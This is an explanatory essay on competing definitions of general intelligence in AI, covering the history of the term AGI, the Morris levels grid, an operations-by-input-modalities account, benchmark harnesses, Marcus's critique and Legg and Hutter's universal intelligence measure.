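# What "general intelligence" means and how the answer changes the assessment of AI systems

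## What people disagree about when they call a system general

Stockfish, a chess program, plays better than any human but does nothing else. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a vast amount of text to predict the next word, and that training gives it hundreds of uses. It drafts and translates letters, summarises contracts, writes computer code and holds a conversation on most subjects, though it does some of these things well and others badly.

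Most people would call the language model the more general of the two, but they would disagree about why. It might be general because it does many things, because it could learn new ones, or because a single ability underlies all of them. Researchers and companies use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for a fully general machine, but they mean different things by "general". In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived" after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Neither named a definition or a test, as the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Earlier that year, four academics had argued in *Nature* that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent machines already exist (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Whether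 they are right depends heavily on which standards count as reasonable.

### A working vocabulary

A *task* is a specified problem with a way to score the result. Parallel parking in a driving test is a task because an examiner can check whether the car ends up inside the lines. Being a good driver becomes a task only once someone decides how to score it.

An *operation* is something a system does to an input, such as counting, comparing, translating, summarising or planning. An *input modality* is a kind of input, such as text, images, sound, video or sensor readings. Operations and modalities vary separately. A person can perform one operation on three modalities by counting the apples in a photograph, the strokes of a church clock and the names on a list. Transcribing, translating and summarising a voicemail are three operations on one modality.

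A *narrow system* is built or trained for a single task or a small, fixed set of tasks. *Debates on the Nature of Artificial General Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2024) gives the example of speech recognition on a phone, which can transcribe what the phone's owner dictates but cannot respond to it intelligently. A narrow system can still be very good at its task, as Stockfish is, which only plays chess but plays it better than any human.

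So we also need to distinguish *capability*, which is how difficult the tasks are that a system can do, from *generality*, which is how widely its competence is spread. A concert violinist who cannot cook or drive is more capable but less general than a neighbour who can mend a tap, help with homework and cook a passable dinner. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, built a grid on much the same distinction. Its rows are levels of performance relative to people: a "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Its columns are "narrow" and "general". Stockfish is in the superhuman narrow cell. The chatbots of September 2023 were in the lowest cell for general AI, "emerging", because they wrote short essays and simple code competently but were at the emerging level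 on most tasks, including mathematics. Those ratings are three years old, but the grid shows how a system can be both mediocre and general.

Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches some target level of performance, so how general a system looks depends on the target. The 2023 chatbots look very broad if the target is low, but most of that breadth disappears if it is set at the 90th percentile. Dividing generality into two columns is also crude. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) objected that this makes generality an all-or-nothing property, and they proposed five degrees of it. No mature formal theory exists that would settle how many degrees there should be, as *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, acknowledges. The page says that humans are easily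 recognized as more general than fruit flies, but that it is hard to say by how much.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare systems. Over the years, many benchmarks have expanded to cover a wider range of tasks. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman’s Law of Diminishing Returns*, explains that their designers want to deter developers from specialising in a single task, but he finds it unclear whether the highest-scoring methods are the most general.

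A benchmark score can depend heavily on the *harness*, the software around a model during a test that manages its memory, its tools and the number of attempts it gets. For example, ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts a system in unfamiliar environments and leaves it to work out the goal without written instructions. According to the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. A score is therefore incomplete unless the harness is reported with it.

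### Where the term came from

The founders of AI research wanted to build general machines from the start and expected to succeed soon. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as promising, in three to eight years, a machine that could read Shakespeare, tell jokes, grease a car, play office politics and get into a fight. His list includes both mental and physical tasks and doesn't distinguish between them.

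Over the next decades the field produced narrow systems. Working this way made sense because a game's rules limit its scope, which makes it a better first object of study than the whole of reality, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains. But by the late 1990s some researchers felt that the field had come to study only games. Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*) that the new term was a reaction to projects such as Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, and an attempt to get back to the original goal. In 2019, Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* still criticised the field's "ongoing fascination with outperforming humans at board games or video games".

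Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing on broadly capable AI. He thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends, and Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The rival phrase "strong AI" implied that all existing systems were weak, which seemed unfair for systems such as Deep Blue, and philosophers already used it for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Goertzel liked that the new term echoed the "general factor" that psychologists look for behind IQ scores. He was less happy with the word "general" because, he wrote, no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general.

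Years later he learned that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase first, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about how molecular manufacturing and advanced AI might destabilise the balance of military power. Gubrud meant systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise require human intelligence.

Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research when the term was coined, described it to Scientific American as a pejorative. She said it split the field into people doing meaningful work and people supposedly wasting their time on games. Some of that supposedly frivolous work later helped advance machine intelligence.

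Researchers found that it is far easier to build a program that wins at chess than a robot that folds laundry or fixes plumbing. According to Mitchell, they then narrowed the definition of AGI to cover only "cognitive tasks". Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind, describes AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". OpenAI's charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Mitchell interprets "most" as excluding jobs that require physical ability. In practice, the standard has become what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

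Researchers disagree about whether AGI requires physical skill. Morris and colleagues hold that physical skill adds to a system's generality but is not required for AGI, whereas the ability to learn new skills is. Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues (2025) also leave out physical tasks in *A Definition of AGI*. They reserve the name "Replacement AI" for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. A few tests do require physical skill. In the "coffee test", usually credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must walk into a stranger's house and make a pot of coffee.

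The change made AGI easier to achieve, because most working definitions no longer require a system to be able to grease a car, as Minsky's did. Leaving out physical tasks may be sensible, but it assumes that the mental part of intelligence can be cleanly separated from the rest. Mitchell reports that many people who study human and animal minds doubt that it can.

### Two questions that sort the definitions

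Dozens of definitions of general intelligence are in circulation. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by two questions. The first is whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do.

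There are five definitions to place, including the two already given from Hassabis and OpenAI. Legg and his colleague Marcus Hutter proposed the third in 2007, and the roboticist Murray Shanahan proposed the fourth in 2015. The fifth is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, the goal that Goldfeder and colleagues recommend in place of AGI.

| Definition | Do or learn? | Over what range? |
|---|---|---|
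| Legg and Hutter: ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments" | Do | Anything a computer could in principle represent |
| Hassabis: "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do" | Do | Anything humans can do, physical tasks aside |
| OpenAI's charter: "most economically valuable work" | Do | Anything important that humans can do |
| Shanahan: "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human" | Learn | Anything humans can do |
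| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence: can adapt to exceed humans at any human task, and to useful tasks beyond them | Learn | Anything important, human or not |

Systems that otherwise look alike can be judged differently depending on whether generality means doing tasks or learning them. A program that arrives with ten thousand skills but can never acquire another might satisfy Hassabis's wording but would fail Shanahan's. The reverse is true of a program that arrives with almost no skills but masters any human job in a week. The two definitions also call for different tests. Learning has an obvious measure, the speed at which a system picks up a new task, while a definition based on doing requires an ever-growing list of benchmarks. Goldfeder and colleagues count this as a point in favour of learning, which is fair, though someone still has to choose which new tasks to time.

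People switch between positions without noticing. In December 2025 Hassabis publicly objected to the argument that human intelligence is specialised, made by Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the classification. Hassabis replied that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. This use of "general" differs from his own definition in the table in two ways, by referring to what a system can "learn" and by covering "anything". Both uses are reasonable, but evidence that a system is general in one sense is not evidence that it is general in the other.

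The two questions don't cover how well the system must perform or which humans it has to match, an ambiguity that Morris and colleagues found in several older definitions. They also leave out what inside a system produces its breadth. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorts definitions into four families, based on breadth of tasks, transfer to new tasks, lists of capabilities, or a single unifying mechanism, and the last family covers the source of breadth. The paper concludes that none of the four gives a workable definition alone.

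### Four accounts and a denial

Four accounts of generality are in serious use. On one account, a system is general to the extent that it can perform many operations on many kinds of input. On another, it is general if it succeeds across a wide range of tasks, usually at a level fixed by human performance. Chollet and those who follow him judge generality by *skill-acquisition efficiency*, meaning how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge. An older account, from psychology, is based on a *general factor*, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across different tests. By contrast, the psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural."

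The choice has practical consequences because it determines what people can infer from success on one task about performance on others. When a person passes the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, an employer can infer a good deal about how that person will handle work the exam didn't cover. Mitchell warned in Scientific American against making the same inference about a machine, because such exams don't distinguish a system that repeats its training data from one that can think flexibly.

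How much a model's pass on the bar exam shows depends on which account of general intelligence one accepts. If a general factor underlies AI models' scores, a model that beats its rivals on the bar exam will probably beat them on a medical exam too. Someone who counts tasks would add the exam to the count and wait for a wider sample. On the operations account, the pass is good evidence that the model can compare and apply rules in written text, but it leaves open whether the model could follow a recorded interview with a client. Chollet's followers would give the pass little weight if the model had trained on thousands of past papers, but a lot if it had only read a textbook once. If no intelligence is general, the pass is evidence about bar exams and similar tests, and ability in medicine has to be tested separately.

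## Generality as many operations on many kinds of input

On the operations account, a system is general to the extent that it can apply many operations to many input modalities. An *operation-input table* lists operations as rows and input modalities as columns, and each cell is one ability. Six operations and five modalities give thirty cells. Nobody seems to have published the account as a formula or a test, so the rows and columns here are only an illustration.

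| | Text | Images | Sound | Video | Sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Count** | names on a list | apples in a photograph | strokes of a church clock | cars passing a camera | steps in a phone's motion data |
| **Classify** | an email as spam or not | a photograph as cat or dog | a birdsong by species | a clip by sport | an engine's vibration as normal or faulty |
| **Compare** | two drafts of a contract | two X-rays of one wrist | two recordings of a sonata | two takes of a scene | this winter's power use with last winter's |
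| **Translate** | a German letter into English | a photographed menu into English | spoken Spanish into English | signing into English | a heart trace into plain English |
| **Summarise** | a long report | a holiday album | an hour-long phone call | a football match | a night of heart-rate data |
| **Plan** | a journey from a timetable | a route from a picture of a map | a morning's errands from a voicemail | a repair from footage of the leak | a robot's path from its distance sensors |

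Stockfish, the chess program, fills a small part of the cell for planning from text. It can plan a move from a position in written notation, but it cannot plan a journey from a timetable. An image classifier, which assigns each photograph to a category, fills one cell. A language model that accepts only text can fill the text column, which has six cells. A similarity search that works on every modality fills the "compare" row, which has five cells. It only finds the stored items most like a given input, such as a song or a photograph.

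A multimodal model, which accepts images and often sound and video as well as text, covers most of the table, though its coverage is probably thinner towards the right. *Generalist Multimodal AI* (2024), a review of such systems, found that research had concentrated on text and images, and reserved the name "generalist" for models that go beyond those two.

The text-only model and the similarity search fill almost the same number of cells, but few people would call them almost equally general. This is because the text-only model can perform many more operations on text than the six in the table, whereas the similarity search can only compare inputs.

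### Thirty specialists or eleven parts

An engineer could fill the whole table by building thirty separate programs, one for each cell, or by building parts that work in combination. An *encoder* turns an input into numbers that the rest of the system can use. If five encoders, one for each modality, produce the same kind of numbers, a *shared representation*, the engineer has to build each of the six operations only once, for a total of eleven parts.

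Performing *m* operations on *n* modalities requires *m* × *n* specialists but only *m* + *n* shared parts, and the difference grows with the size of the table. Sixty operations on ten modalities would take 600 specialists or 70 parts. Adding smell to the original table would take six more specialists or one more encoder. The table also leaves out the form of the answer. If the system had to reply in any of the five modalities, there would be 6 × 5 × 5 = 150 combinations, which could be covered by the original eleven parts plus five decoders to produce the output, or sixteen parts in total.

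The designers of the similarity search, for example, train the encoders for photographs and for sounds so that a picture of a barking dog and a recording of barking receive similar lists of numbers. The search then only has to calculate which lists are closest, whether they came from pictures or sounds.

Eleven parts are enough only if every encoder preserves the information that every operation needs. If the image encoder records that a photograph shows a bowl of apples but not how many there are, even a perfect counting procedure will fail. Experiments are needed to determine whether operations learned on one modality work on another.

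Real models are also less tidy than the arithmetic, since a language model has no separate parts for counting and summarising, but they still roughly follow the recipe. *OFASys* (2022), which presents software for building generalist models, describes them as taking any task in ordinary language and using one representation for each modality across all tasks. Having fewer parts does not necessarily mean less work. According to the paper, a generalist model takes much more complicated engineering than a model for one task, because the designers have to manage how all the modalities and tasks affect each other.

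This ambition goes back at least to the 1950s, when Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw began the General Problem Solver, a program that applied one procedure to many puzzles. It compared the present situation with the goal, then looked for a step that would reduce the difference. But a person had to describe each puzzle in the program's own notation before it could start. *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (Ernst and Newell, 1967) discusses this problem of notation.

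A general method for making systems does not necessarily produce a general system. An engineer could use the same training method to build all thirty specialists, and each would still do only one thing. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of the first successful algorithm for Go, a variant of which broke records in chess and excelled at Atari video games. The method is impressively broad, but a copy trained only on chess still plays only chess. Before the term AGI was in wide use, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* that "Genericity is not the same as generality." He called neural networks "generically" intelligent because people can train them on so many problems.

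### Thoughts made of reusable parts

The philosopher Gareth Evans made a similar argument about human thought in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). According to his Generality Constraint, someone who can think that Anna is tall and that Ben is hungry must also be able to think that Anna is hungry and that Ben is tall. Someone who couldn't would have only two unconnected reactions, not the concepts of Anna, Ben, height and hunger. Evans treated each thought as a point where two series cross. For the thought that Anna is tall, one series is everything the person can think about Anna, and the other is everyone the person can think of as tall. He made an exception for combinations that make no sense, such as "Tuesday is hungry".

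Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), made a related claim about psychology and used it against the neural networks of the time. They pointed out that any speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", a property they called *systematicity*. Someone who had only memorised a phrase book might know one sentence and not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by saying that minds build thoughts out of reusable parts according to rules. They argued that a network could just as easily have one of the two abilities as both, so even if a network were systematic, its basic design would not explain why.

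Thirty specialists are like the phrase book, and eleven combinable parts are like the grammar. The comparison supports the idea that recombination is central to general thought, but it only partly holds. Evans stated a condition for having any concept at all, whereas on the operations account generality comes in degrees. He, Fodor and Pylyshyn were also concerned with what people think about, not with whether the information arrives by eye or by ear. People regularly fail to transfer an operation from one kind of input to another. Most can summarise a newspaper article but few can summarise a heart trace, so humans would not count as general if generality required every combination of operation and input.

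### When the operation arrives in words

The closest published statement of this account is *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford. They argued that the chatbots of the time had achieved general intelligence in five ways: topics, tasks, modalities, languages and instructability.

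Tasks correspond roughly to the rows of the table and modalities to its columns. Topics and languages divide each cell further, since a model might summarise English news stories well and Swahili court judgments badly. *Instructability* is the ability to take on a new task from a description alone or a few worked examples in the user's request. This most distinguishes Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's account from a simple count of cells. They consider a system trained on a fixed list of tasks narrow, however long the list. They would not call a bundle of thirty specialists general, even though it would fill the whole table, because it could not take on a thirty-first task when a user asked.

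An earlier paper had given a formula for part of this. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, introduced GPT-2, one of OpenAI's early language models. They described a system for a single task as one that estimates

p(output | input),

which is the probability of each possible output given the input. A general system may have to do different things with the same input. A German letter calls for one output if the user wants a translation and another if the user wants a summary. So the system must take account of the task as well:

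p(output | input, task).

Engineers had often built a separate component for each task. It is simpler to state the task in words as part of the input. A training example for translation could consist of the words "translate to french", an English text and its French version.

Radford and colleagues suspected that a model might not need examples in this format, because web pages already contain demonstrations of many tasks, such as when someone quotes a French phrase and then explains it in English. They trained GPT-2 to predict the next word across about eight million web documents, then tested it on tasks without further training. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages, it scored 55 on a scale where 100 means complete agreement with the reference answers. GPT-2 matched or beat three of four baseline systems without a question-answering component and without using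 the more than 127,000 training examples available for the task.

GPT-2 took only text as input, so it covered only one column. The formula does not specify the modality, so the input could also be a photograph.

A system that accepts instructions in words can attempt any operation a user can describe, while a machine with six buttons has only six operations. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made up the word "equiantonyms" for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "push" and "pull", to show how a user could define a new task in a single sentence. Instructions can also chain operations together. A user might ask a model to count the eggs in a photograph of a fridge, compare the number with a recipe and plan the shopping. Even six operations allow 216 three-step sequences, counting those that repeat a step.

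People can use words to ask a system for a new operation, but the system may not be capable of performing it. For example, "Name next week's winning lottery numbers" is a clear instruction that no system can reliably carry out.

### Marcus's reply

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 machine they call the first true general-purpose electronic computer. Later machines were far faster and more reliable, but ENIAC could already follow loops and conditional instructions, so people could program it to solve many kinds of problem. The writer Robin Sloan took a similar view in an essay that Willison (2026) quotes. Sloan concluded that "generality has been achieved" with language models, because developers had trained every earlier landmark system, from the Perceptron to the protein-folding program AlphaFold, for a particular purpose.

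*Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023) appeared within about a week of the 2023 essay. In it, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis accused the essay of lowering the standard for AGI. They wrote that the models of the time could not count, multiply five-digit numbers or reliably follow the rules of chess, even though the models' training data presumably explained how.

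These examples describe the models of 2023 and would have to be retested before they could count against a current one. They were fair objections at the time because Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had claimed more than breadth. The two wrote that the models could "perform competently at pretty much any information task" that humans can do, provided that the task can be put in words and the result measured. A few ordinary tasks that a nine-year-old does better are enough to cast doubt on that claim, since it covers nearly every combination of operation and input.

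Marcus also argued that usefulness for many purposes doesn't make something intelligent. Graphics chips were designed for video games and turned out to be good for training neural networks, and the World Wide Web began as a way to share scientific papers, but neither is a general intelligence. This is right, but it doesn't answer the argument for language models. A language model can summarise a letter when asked, whereas a graphics chip needs someone to write a program first. The comparison is a stronger objection to the ENIAC analogy, since ENIAC also needed a programmer for every new problem and was general-purpose in much the same way as a graphics chip.

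He also argued that if language models were really AGI, "presumably everybody would use them, for everything", whereas people working on robotics, planning and image interpretation mostly used other methods. Robotics has changed since then, and by 2025 researchers were testing "vision-language-action" models, which take in images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. But the argument was weak even in 2023, because a general system need not be the best at anything. People use calculators for long sums because calculators are faster and make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't mean people lack general intelligence.

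Marcus and Davis also raised an objection that is harder to answer. Outsiders could not inspect the training data, so they could not check Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that the models could do tasks they had not trained on. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how many law exams GPT-4 had seen. An invented task such as finding equiantonyms helps for a while, but the essay is on the web, so later models may well have trained on it.

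On balance, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig identified a real difference between language models and earlier systems, but overstated how well the models of 2023 performed across their wider range of tasks and inputs.

### How many operations are there?

The coverage figures depend on how the operations are divided, and a different division can reverse the ranking of two systems. The table has one row for "translate", but it could have a row for each direction of translation between two languages, which for fifty languages would be 50 × 49 = 2,450 rows. In the original table, a program that only translates fills one of the six text cells, and a text-only model that can do everything in the text column except translate fills five. With a row for each direction, the text column has 2,455 cells, of which the translation program fills 2,450 and the model still fills five.

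If one system can do everything another can and more, it is the more general of the two however the operations and inputs are divided. A multimodal model that keeps all the abilities of a text-only model and adds images is therefore more general than the text-only model. The translation program and the text-only model can't be ranked this way, because each can do something the other can't. The same is true of the earlier pair, the text-only model and the similarity search. A defender of the account can accept the consequence that generality ranks only some pairs of systems and that a bare percentage of cells means little.

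A more ambitious reply is to use evidence from training to decide where one operation ends and another begins. If a system that learns to translate some pairs of languages can then translate other pairs without examples, translation counts as one operation for that system. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig report that large models can translate between pairs of languages with no example translations in their training data. Counting this way would stop anyone from inflating the total with thousands of near-identical rows. But it also makes the number of operations depend on the system, so two systems might need different tables.

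### Wide but shallow coverage

A model might also attempt the task in every cell without doing any of them well. *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tested a range of models on perception, reasoning and control. GPT-5, which the paper calls the strongest general-purpose model, struggled with questions about three-dimensional space, cooperative multiplayer games, and sending the right commands to other software during a conversation. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may have different weaknesses, but the result shows that a system with very broad coverage can still perform poorly in scattered cells.

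This objection applies more to careless reporting than to the account itself. Generality and capability are separate, so a fair description of a system needs both the cells it fills and the pass mark for each. A pocket calculator has the opposite profile, since it is highly capable but narrow. Four academics who argued in *Nature* that general machines already exist used it as an example of something that lacks general intelligence despite superhuman arithmetic, Daily Nous reports.

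A pass mark still has to be chosen. In *Does higher performance across tasks indicate a stronger capability of MLLM* (an MLLM is a multimodal large language model), Fei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) check whether a generalist model beats the best specialist at a task. When it does, they take this as evidence of "synergy", meaning that knowledge from other tasks or modalities has helped. *On Path to Multimodal Generalist* (2025) describes their benchmark as having over 700 tasks and 325,800 test items, on which the team compared more than 100 models.

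Beating the specialist rules out shallow coverage, but it is weaker evidence of synergy, because the generalist may be a bigger network or have had more data for that task. The team used this comparison as a shortcut to avoid testing how each task affects every other, which would have taken a great deal of computing. The comparison would also be too strict as a pass mark for generality, because a human loses to specialist programs at chess and arithmetic and would get no credit for either.

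### When tools do the work

Suppose a text-only model receives a voicemail, passes it to a separate transcription program and summarises the transcript. The model seems able to summarise speech as well as text, but it only processed text. Much of a multimodal model's apparent breadth could come from similar conversion programs.

In one respect this is the eleven-part design with written text as the shared representation, but text serves some purposes poorly. A transcript of a voicemail loses the tone of voice, and a speech transcriber given a recording of a church clock may produce nothing, so the model would have no strokes to count. Testing the whole column would show how much the converter had contributed.

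The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes rejects the idea that reliance on tools counts against generality. His *Response to Blake Richards* answers a claim by Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, that no single system would ever fold proteins, manage traffic, design materials and chat about a visit from one's grandmother. Byrnes agrees that these skills have little in common, but argues that working out what kind of system would solve each problem, and then building it, takes much the same ability. If a truly general AI didn't know how to fold proteins, it would download AlphaFold, and if AlphaFold didn't exist, it would read the textbooks and start trying to invent it. Byrnes wants the G in AGI to mean "general as in not specific", as in "in general, Boston has nice weather", rather than general like a mathematical proof that covers every case.

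Yudkowsky gives another reason not to disqualify a system for having specialised parts. He describes human intelligence as a "supersystem" of many subsystems, each specialised for some internal function, as the heart is specialised for supplying oxygen. On this view, a general intelligence can have specialised parts and may even need them.

Byrnes's reply works for a system that chooses, finds or builds its own tools. It is much weaker for a system whose developers have connected thirty tools in advance and written a rule for when to use each. An examiner could tell the two apart by removing a tool, or by setting a problem that none of the tools covers, because only the first system would look for another way. A description of coverage should also list the tools the system had, for the same reason that a benchmark score should be reported with the harness used.

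### What success in one cell shows

This account predicts that a narrow system can reach any level of capability in one cell of the table, including a superhuman level, without being general. The system needs only what that cell requires, and nothing in the definition of an operation or a modality links that cell to any other. An observer can therefore infer little about the system's performance in other cells from its success in one.

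One success is limited evidence about the other cells, and how limited depends on how the system works. Suppose that a system consists of shared parts and correctly counts the apples in photographs. Its counting works and its image encoder preserves number, which is some evidence about the four other cells in the "count" row and the five other cells in the image column. The remaining twenty cells use neither part. If the system is instead a specialist, its success is not evidence even about the nine cells in the same row or column.

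The number of tests needed differs in the same way. If the eleven parts worked in every combination, six tests could exercise all of them, with one test for each operation and every modality included at least once. Thirty specialists would need thirty tests, so an examiner who doesn't know how a system works can't safely assume that six are enough.

In *Blake Richards on why he is skeptical of existential risk*, a set of interview extracts, Richards says of an AI that is very good at writing code, "I’m not convinced that it’s going to be good at other things." He therefore doubts that AI systems which write ever better AI systems would improve at everything at once, since each new system might be better at programming but no better at persuading people or folding proteins. He grants that large language models transfer well to related language tasks. But he read the results for Gato, a single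 DeepMind model trained on many different tasks, as showing that training within a domain still worked better than training across all domains.

A reader who commented on the extracts countered that language models had already shown strong potential for both programming and persuasion. This shows that one system can have both abilities, but not that learning to program made the model persuasive. The training text contained plenty of code and plenty of argument, so the two abilities could have developed separately. To find out whether learning to program helped, researchers would have to train otherwise similar models with and without the code and compare how persuasive they are.

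## Generality as success across many tasks

Generality can be measured by how well a system does on a large number of tasks, regardless of how its abilities fit together. By this measure, a model that can both program and persuade is more general than one that can only program, even if learning one skill didn't improve the other. The hard part is choosing the tasks and deciding how much each should count. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) includes every task that a computer program could describe. Most later measures of this kind include only tasks that people can do.

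### Every environment a computer could describe

Legg and Hutter treat a task as an exchange between an *agent* (the person, animal or machine taking the test) and an *environment*. In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, sees the result and gets a dollar if the guess was right. Rewards replace instructions because an examiner can't tell a dog or an unfamiliar machine what the goal is.

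They define the *universal intelligence* of an agent as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
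- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on one fixed computer, the *reference machine*.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter could not give them all the same weight. They gave more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, an intelligent person would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58, but nobody would consider 58 a good answer. Legg and Hutter wanted agents that reason this way to do better on average.

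Suppose only three environments exist. In the first, pressing the left of two buttons always gives a reward. In the second, the agent gets a reward only for switching buttons. The third is chess. The complexities in the table are invented, and the real figure for chess would be much higher.

| Environment | K, in bits | Weight | V for a chess machine | V for a simple learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
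| Left button pays | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Switching pays | 8 | 1/256 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 30 | about 1 in a billion | 1 | 0 |

The chess machine scores about 0.0000000009. The simple learner scores 0.9/32 + 0.5/256, or about 0.03, some 32 million times as much. If the learner also learned to play perfect chess, its score would barely increase. An agent that mastered both switching and chess but never noticed that the left button gives a reward would score about an eighth as much as the learner.

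Legg and Hutter accept this kind of result. They rank Deep Blue below a program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well in the past. They point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be formidable, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. They are less sure where a human would rank. People would do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and some learning programs might do better in environments very different from ours.

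The weights also make the measure narrower than it looks. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine an agent's score almost completely, although almost all environments, presumably including running a hospital, are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor altogether. That appeal has a gap, because the razor is advice about which explanation to believe, and it can be good advice without making success in simple environments more important.

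### The choice of reference machine

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. An examiner who has found a 40-bit program for an environment can't in general be sure that no shorter one exists. Legg and Hutter suggested approximating Υ by generating programs at random, testing the agent in the environments those programs describe and weighting each result by the length of the program.

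They did not think this made the definition worthless, and compared it to the definition of randomness. A sequence of digits is random if it contains no significant regularity, which nobody can fully check. If mathematicians defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. This is a good reason to keep a definition separate from the tests for it, and it applies to any account that equates generality with success on a list of benchmarks.

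The reference machine is a more serious problem. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, just as a recipe is shorter if the cook already knows how to make the sauce. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which doesn't matter for many purposes. But K is an exponent in this formula, so a 20-bit change in K changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

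If a reference machine had the rules of chess built in and only clumsy instructions for buttons, chess might take 3 bits and the two button environments 25 and 28. The chess machine would then score 1/8, more than four million times as much as the simple learner, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking of agents could change in this way, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be without that restriction. For any rule a computer could follow, even a foolish one such as always pressing the left button, they construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule but gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. If the reference machine gives this environment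 an enormous weight, following the rule is close to the best an agent can do.

This method can bring any computable rule arbitrarily close to the maximum score. It can also bring AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on the original machine, arbitrarily close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure, which Hutter co-invented, is "entirely subjective". Their machines are contrived, and a convincing case for one natural reference machine would largely answer their objection, but in 2015 they saw no such answer in sight.

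### Levels and degrees relative to people

The human-referenced versions avoid these difficulties by starting from tasks that people do. Morris and colleagues want tasks that people value for economic, social or artistic reasons, even if they are harder to score automatically. Their grid of performance and generality has six levels. The examples are theirs, and the ratings date from September 2023.

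| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none yet |
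| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | Stockfish | none yet |

To earn a general rating, a system must reach the required performance on most cognitive tasks and be able to learn new skills. Morris and colleagues rate what a system can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, because laws or public attitudes might keep a capable system out of use.

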